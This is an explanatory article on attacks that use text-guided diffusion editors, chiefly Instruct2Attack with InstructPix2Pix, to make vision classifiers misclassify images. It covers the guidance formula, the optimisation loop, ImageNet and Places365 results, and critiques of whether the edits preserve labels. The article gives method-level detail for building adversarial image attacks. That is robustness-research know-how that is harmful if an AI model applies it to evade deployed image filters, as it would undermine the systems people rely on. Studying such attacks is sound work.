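# Instruction-guided and text-guided image editors used to fool vision classifiers

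## How does a text-guided image editor work, and when has it fooled a classifier?

A text-guided image editor is a generative model that changes an existing picture to fit a piece of text. Given a photograph of a street and the words "make it in snow", it returns the same street under snow. Researchers who study the reliability of computer vision use these editors to look for pictures that an image classifier gets wrong even though a person would still recognise the object at once. However, an editor can also change the object itself, and if it turns a dog into a wolf, a classifier that changes its answer from dog to wolf is correct.

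### From pixel noise to visible changes

An image classifier computes a score for each class in a fixed list and assigns the picture to the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures it classifies correctly this way. Classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 classes. Many of these classes are narrow. For example, ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds but no general "dog" class.

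An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made the first ones for modern image networks. They searched for the small change to a photograph that most increased the network's error, and the network misclassified pictures whose alteration people could hardly perceive. The same change also fooled a second network that had learned from different photographs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the effect with a panda: the network labels one picture "panda" and gives another answer for a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. In symbols, with $x$ the original picture, $y$ its label and $f$ the classifier, the attacker looks for an $\tilde{x}$ such that

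$$\|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(\tilde{x})\neq y .$$

A common bound $\epsilon$ on ImageNet is 4/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that researchers choose a bound $\epsilon$ small enough that the altered picture must still belong to the same class, so they don't need people to check the label. The overview calls this setting a toy game that is good for basic research because it is clear and hard, but irrelevant to most practical security.

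Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers seldom need to hide their changes. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it as long as they can follow the fight. For more realistic games, they propose rules such as the "content-preserving perturbation", where the attacker receives a given picture and may change anything except what it shows. They also describe a looser game in which the attacker may submit any picture of a cat. Attacks through image editing usually fall between the two, since the attacker starts from a given photograph but has to preserve only the class, not the individual animal.

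The other motive for these attacks is diagnosis. Adversarial pixel noise is unlikely to occur in a natural photograph, and it is hard to tell from the noise why the network failed. In *Instruct2Attack*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for steering an attack with instructions about weather, lighting or style. If a classifier misses a dog because the lawn turned white, an engineer can name the fault and perhaps fix it. Attacks that make visible, meaningful changes like this are called semantic attacks. They give up the guarantee that came with the small bound on pixel changes, so when an attacker may change the weather, colours and background, somebody has to check that the dog is still there.

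### Latent diffusion, from photograph to noise and back

Most of the editors in this literature build on latent diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this five-part design, which the public text-to-image model Stable Diffusion uses.

An encoder first compresses the picture into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent. In the configuration that Liu and colleagues use, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each (196,608 numbers) becomes a latent of 32 by 32 by 4 (4,096 numbers). Rombach and colleagues kept the compression mild, so the encoder discards mainly fine detail that people barely notice. Because of this loss, a photograph that is encoded and decoded without any edit still comes back slightly altered.

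The second ingredient is noise. During training, the system mixes the clean latent $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ (here a noise vector, no longer the pixel bound) in proportions that depend on a step number $t$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

As $t$ increases to its maximum, the latent goes from nearly clean to almost pure noise. A denoising network $e_\theta$ receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$ and a condition $c$, such as a text. It learns to predict the added noise $\epsilon$ by minimising the squared difference $\|\epsilon-e_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2$. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise. The number of rounds varies, and Liu and colleagues use 20.

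Words enter through a text encoder, which turns them into a text embedding, a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. The denoising network reads the embedding through a mechanism called cross-attention. Each location in the latent produces a query vector, and each word produces a key vector and a value vector. The network compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

$$M=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=MV,$$

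where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The table $M$, the attention map, records how strongly each word acts at each location. For a picture of a bear, the locations that make up the bear carry high weights for the word "bear". When the denoising ends, a decoder turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

Left to itself, the text steers this process rather weakly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a remedy that nearly all later systems adopted. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the condition and one with a blank in its place ($\varnothing$), and the system exaggerates the difference:

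$$\tilde{e}=e_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big(e_\theta(z_t,c)-e_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big).$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At 0 the text has no effect, at 1 the system uses the ordinary text-conditioned prediction, and above 1 it goes past that prediction, further from what it would have drawn without the text. One network can predict both with and without the text because its trainers blank out the text for a random share of the training examples. Raising $s$ makes images match the text more closely but reduces their variety, according to *Generative Models* (2026).

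Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to an older method that steered the denoising with the gradient of a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans objected, among other things, that such steering looks like an adversarial attack on a classifier, so good scores on classifier-based quality measures might mean little. Instruct2Attack uses a classifier's gradient in the process again, this time as a deliberate attack.

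### Editing by changing the caption

The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) distinguishes two ways to tell an image editor what to change. The user can describe the finished picture ("A puppy with a hat and a smile") or give an instruction ("Remove the hat"). Descriptions came first because text-to-image models already took captions as input.

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to edit an image by changing its caption while largely keeping its layout. The paper reports that adding "white" to "dog" in the caption and rerunning the model often changes the dog's shape as well, even from the same starting noise. It also finds that the attention maps largely determine the layout. The method, Prompt-to-Prompt, therefore runs the model on the old and new captions side by side from the same noise and,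 at each step, replaces the second run's maps with those of the first. If "dog" is changed to "cat", the cat appears where the dog was.

Copying the maps for all steps can preserve too much of the original picture. In one example, a bicycle that should become a car stays a bicycle. Since the layout forms early, the method copies the maps only for the first part of the process. When the new caption adds a phrase, such as snow on a street with a parked car, the method copies the maps of the words that both captions share and computes new maps for the added words. Multiplying a single word's map by a factor strengthens or weakens that word's effect, such as the amount of snow on a "snowy mountain".

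All this assumes that the model generated the first image. A real photograph has no starting noise or attention maps, so the editor must first find noise from which the model would have produced that photograph, a step called inversion. The standard technique runs a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards. Each step adds a small error. Without guidance, these errors have little effect, but a guidance scale well above 1 magnifies them, and the reconstruction drifts away from the photograph.

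Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, repaired this with an optimisation in two stages. They run the process backwards at scale 1 and keep the whole series of latents $z^*_0,\dots,z^*_T$ as a reference track. Then they run it forwards at the usual scale of 7.5, and at each step they adjust the embedding of the blank text, $\varnothing_t$, to minimise

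$$\big\|z^*_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar{z}_t,\varnothing_t,c)\big\|^2,$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the latent that the previous step reached. The caption's own embedding and the network's weights stay as they were, so a user can still edit by swapping words, and one inversion serves any number of edits.

### Editing by command

*InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) removed the need for both the caption and the inversion. Its model takes a photograph and an instruction and produces the edited picture directly, in about nine seconds on a data-centre GPU. Training it required many examples, each containing a picture, an instruction and the edited picture. Nobody had collected such examples, so the researchers generated them.

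Brooks and colleagues first built a dataset of text. They took 700 captions from a web collection and wrote an editing command and a new caption for each by hand. They then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these triplets and used it to generate more, ending with 454,445. From "photograph of a girl riding a horse", for example, it could generate the command "have her ride a dragon" and the caption "photograph of a girl riding a dragon". They used Stable Diffusion with Prompt-to-Prompt to turn each pair of captions into matched pairs of images. Because different edits require different degrees of similarity between the two images, they generated 100 image pairs for each pair of captions, each with a randomly chosen share of copied attention. They then filtered these automatically and kept at most four.

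Training starts from Stable Diffusion's weights. The model receives the latent of the source image as extra input channels alongside the noisy latent, and the command replaces the caption. Although every training picture is synthetic, the model works on real photographs. However, it cannot change the viewpoint, and it miscounts objects. It also sometimes fails to confine the change to the target object, or changes far more than the command asked for.

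InstructPix2Pix's training does not teach it to preserve the class of the main object. Turning a horse into a dragon, for example, counts as a correct training example. An attack that uses InstructPix2Pix and needs the class to stay the same therefore depends on the wording of the instruction and on the settings.

Newer editors have since overtaken InstructPix2Pix in everyday use. The 2025 releases include the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, FLUX.1 Kontext from Black Forest Labs and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, all of which take commands in ordinary language. InstructPix2Pix is relevant here because its weights are public and Instruct2Attack uses them unchanged.

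The settings are two guidance scales, one for the source image ($s_I$) and one for the text ($s_T$). With $c_I$ for the encoded photograph and $c_T$ for the command, each denoising step uses

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde{e}={}&e_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\\&+s_I\,\big(e_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)-e_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\big)\\&+s_T\,\big(e_\theta(z_t,c_I,c_T)-e_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)\big).\end{aligned}$$

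The first bracket isolates the photograph's contribution, and the second isolates what the command adds once the photograph is given. So that the model could make all three kinds of prediction, Brooks and colleagues blanked the image in 5% of the training examples, the text in another 5%, and both in a further 5%.

Liu and colleagues set $s_I=1.5$ and $s_T=7.5$. Collecting terms with these values gives

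$$\tilde{e}=7.5\,e_\theta(z_t,c_I,c_T)-6\,e_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)-0.5\,e_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing).$$

The large negative weight applies to the prediction made from the photograph without an instruction, so each step pushes the image strongly away from what the model would produce if no edit were requested. Raising $s_T$ strengthens the edit, and raising $s_I$ helps preserve the spatial structure of the original.

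Brooks and colleagues got their best results with $s_T$ between 5 and 10 and $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5, and they adjusted both for each picture. An attack study that uses one fixed pair of values for thousands of photographs doesn't make these adjustments, so some of its edits will probably be too strong.

### Two automatic measures

Since nobody wants to inspect thousands of edited pictures by eye, researchers lean on two numbers.

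LPIPS measures the distance between two images, with 0 for identical ones. Zhang, Isola and colleagues proposed it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) because pixel-by-pixel distances don't match how people judge similarity. For example, blurring a picture changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes, LPIPS passes both images through a network trained for classification and takes the activations at several layers. It scales each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two images' activations, averages over the image area and adds up the layers.

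Zhang and colleagues checked such distances against 484,000 human judgements of patches of 64 by 64 pixels, a size they chose partly to keep the meaning of the picture out of the judgements. Two images with a low LPIPS look alike in texture and local structure, but they don't necessarily both show a dog. Adding heavy snowfall to a picture of a dog can produce a high LPIPS even if the dog is still perfectly recognisable.

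CLIP relates images to text by meaning. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training makes the embeddings of the $N$ matching pairs more similar and those of the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs less similar. After training, the similarity between an image embedding and a text embedding scores how well the two match.

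Brooks and colleagues used CLIP to filter their training pairs, keeping those in which the before and after pictures resembled each other, each picture matched its caption, and the change between the pictures pointed in the same direction as the change between the captions. They also found a trade-off between agreement with the source picture and agreement with the edit. CLIP is limited as a check on attacks because it can itself serve as an image classifier. Relying on its score for "a photo of a dog" replaces a person's judgement with the output of another network, which may make errors of its own.

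### The double condition

An edited picture has fooled a classifier when two things hold together:

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad o(\tilde{x})=y,$$

where $o$ stands for the label that people would give. The classifier errs, and the original label is still true. It should also have been right about the unedited photograph, since otherwise the edit explains nothing.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), Song, Kushman and colleagues defined an adversarial example more generally, as any realistic image on which a classifier and people disagree, whether or not it started from an existing picture. They generated handwritten digits from scratch and searched for ones that a classifier misread. One of the classifiers they tested had a mathematical guarantee that pixel changes within a set bound could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. The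 generated digits, which were not restricted by that bound, fooled it 88.8% of the time.

That figure measures the second condition. Only digits that had fooled the classifier were counted, and 88.8% is the share that a majority of five crowd workers still read as the intended digit. For the digit 1 the share was only 57.3%, so more than four in ten of the "ones" that fooled the classifier did not look like ones to a majority of the workers. If the second condition can fail that often with handwritten digits, photographs edited by free-form command deserve at least as much suspicion.

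ImageNet has separate classes for the Siberian husky and the timber wolf. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky on a lawn "timber wolf" after each of three edits.

The first edit uses the command "make it in snow". The lawn turns white and a few flakes settle on the dog's coat, but anyone who knows the breed would still call the animal a husky. The edit therefore preserves the label, and the classifier's answer is an error, probably related to the background.

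In the second case, the editor has replaced the husky with a wolf, either because the command asked for one or because the edit changed more than it was meant to. This edit is label-changing, so the same answer is now correct, but a program that only compares the answer with the old label records a successful attack. If the classifier had still answered "Siberian husky" when shown the wolf, the program would have wrongly recorded that the classifier withstood the attack.

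The third edit leaves a grey smear with something animal-sized in the middle. People would decline to name it, and Song and colleagues gave their crowd workers an "N/A" button for such cases. The second condition fails because the original label no longer usefully describes the image, although no other label has replaced it. The classifier has no "N/A" option and must output one of its 1,000 classes, so we learn little from its choice about how it handles dogs.

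When classes are narrow, it is harder to tell whether an edit has changed the true class. For example, adding snow to a Siberian husky's fur and slightly broadening its head could turn it into an Alaskan malamute, which is a separate ImageNet class. People would still recognize a dog, but many could not tell whether it was a husky. Song and colleagues used only digits and the gender of faces, partly because crowd workers find richer sets of labels more ambiguous. Measuring how often edited photographs still show their original class to people requires human studies.

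### Where a search can act

When a user types an instruction and accepts the output, the edit is benign, meaning that nothing in it was optimised against a classifier. An attack adds a search for an edit that fools the classifier, and this search can be added at three points in the editor.

The first thing an attacker can change is the wording of the instruction. The attacker tries instructions such as "make it in snow" or "make it at night" and keeps those that make the classifier fail. This can work as a black-box attack, without access to the classifier's internals, because the classifier's outputs are enough to rank the candidates. Anyone can read the resulting instruction and judge whether the edit should have left the label unchanged. However, wordings are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow directly from one wording to a slightly better one.

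An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the classifier's internals, can use gradients to adjust the text embedding, the numbers that the text encoder produces, until the classifier changes its answer. The adjusted embedding may not correspond to any words, which is why Mokady and colleagues left the caption's embedding unchanged during inversion. The edited picture may still be labeled "make it in snow", but that instruction no longer describes exactly what steered the edit.

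The last place an attacker can intervene is further inside the editor, in the guidance or the latent. Instruct2Attack keeps the command and its embedding fixed and adjusts how strongly the image and text terms of the guidance formula act on each entry of the latent. Other attacks can change the latent itself, or the noise from which the process starts. Brooks and colleagues show that one photograph and one command yield many different edits when only the noise varies, so an attacker can search without gradients by drawing fresh noise until the classifier fails. Direct changes to the latent allow the widest range of edits, since they can produce anything the decoder can draw, including a wolf, unless the attacker adds a limit such as a cap on LPIPS.

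## How does Instruct2Attack turn an instruction into a misclassified image?

Instruct2Attack fools a classifier without changing the instruction. As InstructPix2Pix carries out a command such as "make it in snow", the attack adjusts 8,192 numbers that weaken the editor's guidance in particular parts of the latent. Liu and colleagues published the method in November 2023, so its results are for the classifiers and editor of that time.

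### Two arrays in the guidance formula

Instruct2Attack takes InstructPix2Pix's guidance formula, with the scales $s_I=1.5$ for the image and $s_T=7.5$ for the text, and multiplies the image term by an array $\alpha$ and the text term by an array $\beta$:

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde{e}={}&e_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\\&+s_I\,\alpha\odot\big(e_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)-e_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\big)\\&+s_T\,\beta\odot\big(e_\theta(z_t,c_I,c_T)-e_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)\big).\end{aligned}$$

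Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Both arrays have the shape of the latent, 32 by 32 by 4, and every entry lies between 0 and 1. Each spatial position corresponds roughly to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, so the attack can keep the snow at full strength on the lawn and weaken it around a dog's ears. The attack uses the same two arrays at all 20 denoising steps.

When every entry is 1, the formula is the ordinary one and the result is a benign edit. Because no entry can rise above 1, the search can only weaken the guidance. Collecting terms shows how the three predictions combine at a single entry of the latent for the four extreme settings:

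| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Weight of photograph with instruction | Weight of photograph alone | Weight of neither | Effect at this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.5 | −6 | −0.5 | The benign edit |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | The photograph without the instruction |
| 0 | 1 | 7.5 | −7.5 | 1 | The instruction without the pull towards the photograph |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Whatever the model draws unprompted |

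The two settings with $\alpha=0$ are the most likely to make the original label wrong, because they remove the direct pull towards the photograph. The text term still depends on the photograph, but it is the difference between two predictions that both use it, so much of what they share cancels out. The denoising network takes the whole latent as input at every step, so the surrounding entries still constrain what it generates where $\alpha=0$. But if low values of $\alpha$ cluster over a dog's head, the model has some freedom to generate a different head.

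### What the search maximises

With $p_y(\tilde{x})$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the original label, and $d$ for the LPIPS distance, the attack looks for the arrays that maximise

$$L(\alpha,\beta)=-\log p_y(\tilde{x})-100\,\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde{x},x)-0.3\big).$$

The first part is the cross-entropy loss, which classifiers are trained to minimize. It grows as the classifier loses confidence in the original label, regardless of which other class gains probability.

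The second part is a penalty that starts when the LPIPS distance between the edited picture and the photograph exceeds 0.3. Liu and colleagues chose this limit partly because their benign edits had an average distance of 0.29, so the attack can change the photograph about as much as an ordinary edit does. The penalty is 100 times the excess. Exceeding the limit by 0.05 therefore adds a penalty of 5 points, slightly more than the 4.6 points the search gains by lowering the original label's probability from near certainty to 1%.

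The objective doesn't measure what a person would see. Its first part rises whether the classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf or the editor redraws the husky as a wolf. Only the wording of the instruction and the limit on LPIPS guard against the redrawing, and LPIPS doesn't measure whether the animal is still a husky.

### How the arrays change

Both arrays start with every entry at 1. In each round, the program runs the full edit with the current arrays, shows the result to the classifier, and computes how $L$ would respond to a small change in each entry. It then updates them:

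$$\alpha\leftarrow P\big(\alpha+0.1\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\alpha L)\big),\qquad \beta\leftarrow P\big(\beta+0.1\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\beta L)\big).$$

The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so each entry moves up or down by 0.1 regardless of how strongly it affects the classifier. The operation $P$ clips each value to the range 0 to 1. In the first round, an entry therefore either drops from 1 to 0.9 or stays at 1, and it needs at least ten rounds to reach 0.

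To get the gradient, the program traces the classifier's score back through the classifier, the image decoder and all 20 denoising steps. This requires white-box access to the classifier and a lot of computation. Each denoising step needs three predictions from the denoising network, so a search that runs the maximum 200 rounds makes 12,000 predictions for one picture, not counting the gradient calculations.

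The search can usually end sooner, because it stops in the first round in which the classifier gives a wrong answer and the LPIPS distance is at most 0.3. This rule also applies to the first picture, the benign edit, so if plain snow already fools the classifier within the limit, the program records a success without optimising anything.

If the picture still exceeds the distance limit, a final step called projection brings it back within the limit by changing the two guidance scales while keeping the optimised arrays fixed. It sets the text scale $s_T$ to 0 and raises the image scale $s_I$ from 1.5 in steps of 0.2, to at most 10, until the distance falls to 0.3. It then keeps that image scale and uses bisection to find the largest text scale between 0 and 20 that respects the limit. Bisection tests the middle of the range and keeps the half that contains the answer, and ten repetitions narrow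 the range to about 0.02.

The projection checks only LPIPS, not the classifier's output, so it can undo a successful attack. It can also end with a text scale above the usual 7.5, which makes the instruction act more strongly at some entries than in a benign edit.

### One husky in the snow

This example again uses the Siberian husky on a lawn, with the command "make it in snow". The numbers below are invented to show how the attack works.

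The editor encodes the photograph and the command, and the program draws one block of random noise that every round starts from. With both arrays full of ones, the first round produces an ordinary snowy lawn. The classifier gives "Siberian husky" a probability of 85%, so the cross-entropy is 0.16. The LPIPS distance is 0.28, and there is no penalty. Since the classifier is still right, the search continues.

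Over the next eight rounds, the gradient updates lower some entries of $\alpha$, so the edited image follows the photograph less closely there, and some entries of $\beta$, so the snow becomes patchy. The classifier then assigns 50% to "timber wolf" and 30% to the husky. A program that checked only the classifier would stop here. But the distance has risen to 0.32, which adds a penalty of 2, more than the cross-entropy of 1.2. The penalty now dominates the gradient for many entries, and the next updates adjust those entries to make the picture look more like the photograph again.

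A few rounds later, the distance is 0.29 and "timber wolf" still leads, at 45% to 35%. Both conditions hold, so the program stops and counts the image as misclassified.

The results table would contain the same entry whether the returned picture still showed a husky or had drifted towards a wolf.

### Where the instructions come from

Liu and colleagues wrote four instructions by hand and used them on every photograph: "make it in snow", "make it at night", "make it a sketch painting" and "make it a vintage photo". They also wanted a fifth instruction suited to each photograph, but writing thousands of these by hand was impractical.

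Instruct2Attack uses two models to write the editing instructions automatically. BLIP-2 writes a caption for each photograph. A text-only version of GPT-4 then receives the caption and the name of the object's class, and returns an instruction and a caption for the edited image. GPT-4's prompt contains 50 examples written by hand.

The prompt also contains rules for GPT-4. The most important rule forbids changing the category of the main object, so if the caption mentions a beer glass, the instruction must not turn it into a wine glass. The instruction must also preserve typical attributes, such as the green of a green mamba. The scene should remain plausible, with no green rocks under orangutans, and GPT-4 should avoid drastic changes such as moving an indoor scene outdoors. Because BLIP-2 makes mistakes, GPT-4 must give the class name priority over the caption. In one example, the caption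 describes a chinchilla being fed a toothbrush, but the class is "syringe". The model answer changes only the colour of the chinchilla.

For a panda, the system proposed adding bamboo to the background, and for two dogs in a yellow tub, it proposed filling the tub with water. These edits plausibly preserve the image's label, but others are less certain to. For a baby's crib, GPT-4 suggested "Add a teddy bear", and ImageNet has a class for teddy bears. A classifier that labels the edited image "teddy bear" has named something in the picture, yet the attack counts this as an error. The handwritten examples don't always follow the rules either, as one moves an insect on the hood of a car to Mars.

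All these precautions apply to the text. GPT-4 doesn't receive the photograph or the edited result, so it can't detect when InstructPix2Pix carries out a harmless command by redrawing the object.

### Results on ImageNet

The main test used the same 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set as RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist pixel noise. Liu and colleagues attacked every photograph once with each of the five instructions and reported the average of the five accuracies.

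Instruct2Attack tests six networks: two older convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two newer ones (ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L), and two transformers (Swin-B and Swin-L). Each has an undefended version and at least one version with adversarial training, which means it was trained on attacked images to make it resist such attacks.

The table compares Instruct2Attack with two other white-box attacks. AutoAttack combines several searches for pixel noise, and here it can change each colour value by at most 4/255. StAdv bends the image slightly by moving pixels. The figures are top-1 accuracies in per cent, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

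| Classifier | Version | Unedited photographs | AutoAttack | StAdv | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | undefended | 69.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarially trained | 52.92 | 25.32 | 29.40 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50 | undefended | 76.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarially trained | 64.02 | 34.96 | 36.56 | 1.42 |
| ConvNeXt-B | undefended | 83.36 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 8.93 |
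| ConvNeXt-B | adversarially trained | 76.02 | 55.82 | 47.56 | 4.12 |
| ConvNeXt-L | undefended | 83.62 | 0.00 | 1.60 | 9.32 |
| ConvNeXt-L | adversarially trained | 78.02 | 58.48 | 51.22 | 4.95 |
| Swin-B | undefended | 81.98 | 0.00 | 2.52 | 8.81 |
| Swin-B | adversarially trained | 76.16 | 56.16 | 47.76 | 3.47 |
| Swin-L | undefended | 85.06 | 0.00 | 2.96 | 8.40 |
| Swin-L | adversarially trained | 78.92 | 59.56 | 51.62 | 4.98 |

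The best-known result, in the last row, is for the adversarially trained Swin-L, which led the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet at the time. Its accuracy was 78.92% on the unedited photographs, 59.56% under AutoAttack and, averaged over the instructions, 4.98% under Instruct2Attack. Instruct2Attack therefore overturned at least about 94% of the model's correct answers on average. Accuracy ranged from 3.56% with the sketch painting instruction to 6.84% with the instructions from GPT-4. An attacker who could choose the best of the five for each photograph would reduce accuracy to 3.56% or lower.

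AutoAttack was limited to faint changes, within 4/255, while Instruct2Attack could edit the scene within an LPIPS distance of 0.3. The gap between 59.56% and 4.98% is therefore not a fair measure of how much better language is than noise for attacks. Adversarial training of this kind prepares a classifier for small pixel changes and evidently gives it little protection against larger ones. When Liu and colleagues allowed a noise attack the same LPIPS distance, it reduced this Swin-L's accuracy to below 4.98%.

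For the same reason, the comparison with older visible attacks needs some care. One of these attacks paints optimised snowflakes over the photograph. The adversarially trained Swin-L kept 62.34% accuracy under it, against 5.90% under Instruct2Attack with the instruction "make it in snow". The two attacks have different limits, measured in different units. A looser limit on the snowflakes would have lowered the 62.34%, though these data don't show by how much.

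On the undefended classifiers, Instruct2Attack is the weakest of the three attacks in the table. AutoAttack reduces accuracy to zero on all six, and StAdv reduces it to between 0% and 3%. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer from an undefended classifier with known internals can use faint noise, which takes much less computation.

### Why adversarial training made things worse

In every pair in the table, the adversarially trained version did worse under Instruct2Attack than the undefended one. This pattern does not appear under AutoAttack or StAdv. Liu and colleagues explain it by saying that their edited pictures lie on the "natural image manifold", the set of images that could plausibly be real photographs. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on real photographs, so they expect it to lower accuracy on these pictures too.

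The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L's lower accuracy on ordinary photographs explains only part of the difference. The undefended model falls from 83.62% to 9.32%, keeping about 11% of its original accuracy, while the adversarially trained one falls from 78.02% to 4.95%, keeping about 6%. If the lower starting accuracy explained the whole difference, the two shares should be closer.

Adversarial training might also give a classifier gradients that are more useful to an image editor, though the experiment didn't test this. A classifier that ignores faint noise changes its answer mainly in response to larger visible features, so its gradient could steer the editor towards changing the dog itself. In that case, some of the extra successes against adversarially trained models would come from pictures whose correct label had changed.

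The claim about the manifold is also open to dispute. *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that classifier-free guidance can push an attacked image away from natural images when the text is ambiguous or conflicts with the picture, which causes visible artefacts. This objection applies to Instruct2Attack, which uses a text scale of 7.5 and applies commands such as "make it at night" to every photograph, whether they suit it or not. Wang and colleagues dropped text guidance from their own attack. Their main criticism is of attacks that alter the latent at one step and leave the remaining steps uncorrected, which doesn't apply to Instruct2Attack because it intervenes at every step.

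Liu and colleagues suggest that the failures reflect gaps in the training data, since snowy and night-time pictures of many objects are rare, which would make the attack a useful diagnostic tool. But this explanation fits poorly with their own control experiment, where the same snow edits without the adversarial search left accuracy close to its level on the unedited photographs.

### Scenes instead of objects

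Liu and colleagues repeated the white-box test on Places365, a dataset of photographs sorted into 365 types of place. They took ten validation images per class, 3,650 in all, and attacked three undefended networks.

| Classifier | Unedited photographs | Pixel noise (PGD) | StAdv | Instruct2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.96 | 0.0 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.70 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
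| DenseNet-161 | 54.50 | 0.0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

PGD (projected gradient descent) is a standard search for pixel noise. All three attacks reduced accuracy almost to zero, and Instruct2Attack was again slightly weaker than the other two. It was the strongest attack on Places365 only when a purification defence cleaned the images before classification. The test included no adversarially trained scene classifiers, so it can't show whether the large advantage on ImageNet carries over to scenes.

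The double condition is harder to meet on Places365 than on ImageNet, because weather and surroundings are usually separate from a labeled object but can be what defines a labeled scene. Places365 has one class for wheat fields and another for snowfields. After "make it in snow", a wheat field may well be a snowfield, and a classifier that changes its answer accordingly is correct. GPT-4's instructions for Places365 included "Add a stream" and "Add a dirt path leading to it", which can cause the same problem because the dataset also has classes for creeks and forest paths. The near-zero accuracies on Places365 are therefore weaker evidence of flaws in the classifiers than the ImageNet figures are.

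### Classifiers that the attack never saw

A white-box attack can still threaten a classifier whose internals are secret if images made to fool one model also fool another, an effect called transfer. Liu and colleagues generated adversarial images using each of the six ImageNet networks and tested them on the other five, separately for undefended and adversarially trained models.

Transferred Instruct2Attack edits lowered the average accuracy of the six adversarially trained models from 71% on unedited photographs to 39.90%, while StAdv's warped images lowered it to 60.75%. StAdv was slightly stronger against the undefended models, lowering their average accuracy from 80% to 54.71%, compared with 57.15% for Instruct2Attack.

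Pictures made to fool strong networks such as Swin-L fooled weak ones such as ResNet-18 more often than the reverse. Instruct2Attack highlights the transfer from Swin-L to ResNet-18, which left ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 17.42%, and reports this as a black-box success rate of 82.58%. That rate includes photographs that ResNet-18 gets wrong before editing. The undefended version misclassifies about 30% of the unedited photographs, and the adversarially trained version about 47%.

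The attack's good transfer could come from weaknesses that many models share, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret it, or from edits that change the correct label. If the editor has turned the husky into a wolf, every competent classifier should stop labelling it "husky", whichever network the attacker used for the search. The paper reports no human labels for the edited pictures, so the transfer figures can't show whether the classifiers share a mistake or correctly recognise what the edited pictures show.

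A later attack fools hidden classifiers without relying on transfer. In *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, Wang and Cullina (2026) assume that the attacker learns only whether the classifier's answer is still right, not its probabilities or gradients. Their program adds noise to the photograph's latent, trying up to 50 random noise patterns per pass. For each pattern, a single call to the denoising network produces a rough estimate of the finished picture, which the program tests on the classifier. Once an estimate fools the classifier, the program adjusts the noise to bring the picture closer to the original and then completes the denoising. If the classifier gets the fully denoised picture right, the program starts another pass. Instruct2Attack couldn't run under these conditions because it needs the classifier's gradient in every round.

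### Later reuse

Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the Instruct2Attack experiments, so the accuracies above come only from the original study. Later papers have mentioned the idea or developed it in other directions. *TRAP* (2025) presents an attack on AI agents that choose between options. Among its predecessors it lists a 2023 method that steers reverse diffusion with free-text instructions, apparently Instruct2Attack. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge attacked images, tested three diffusion-based attacks but not Instruct2Attack.

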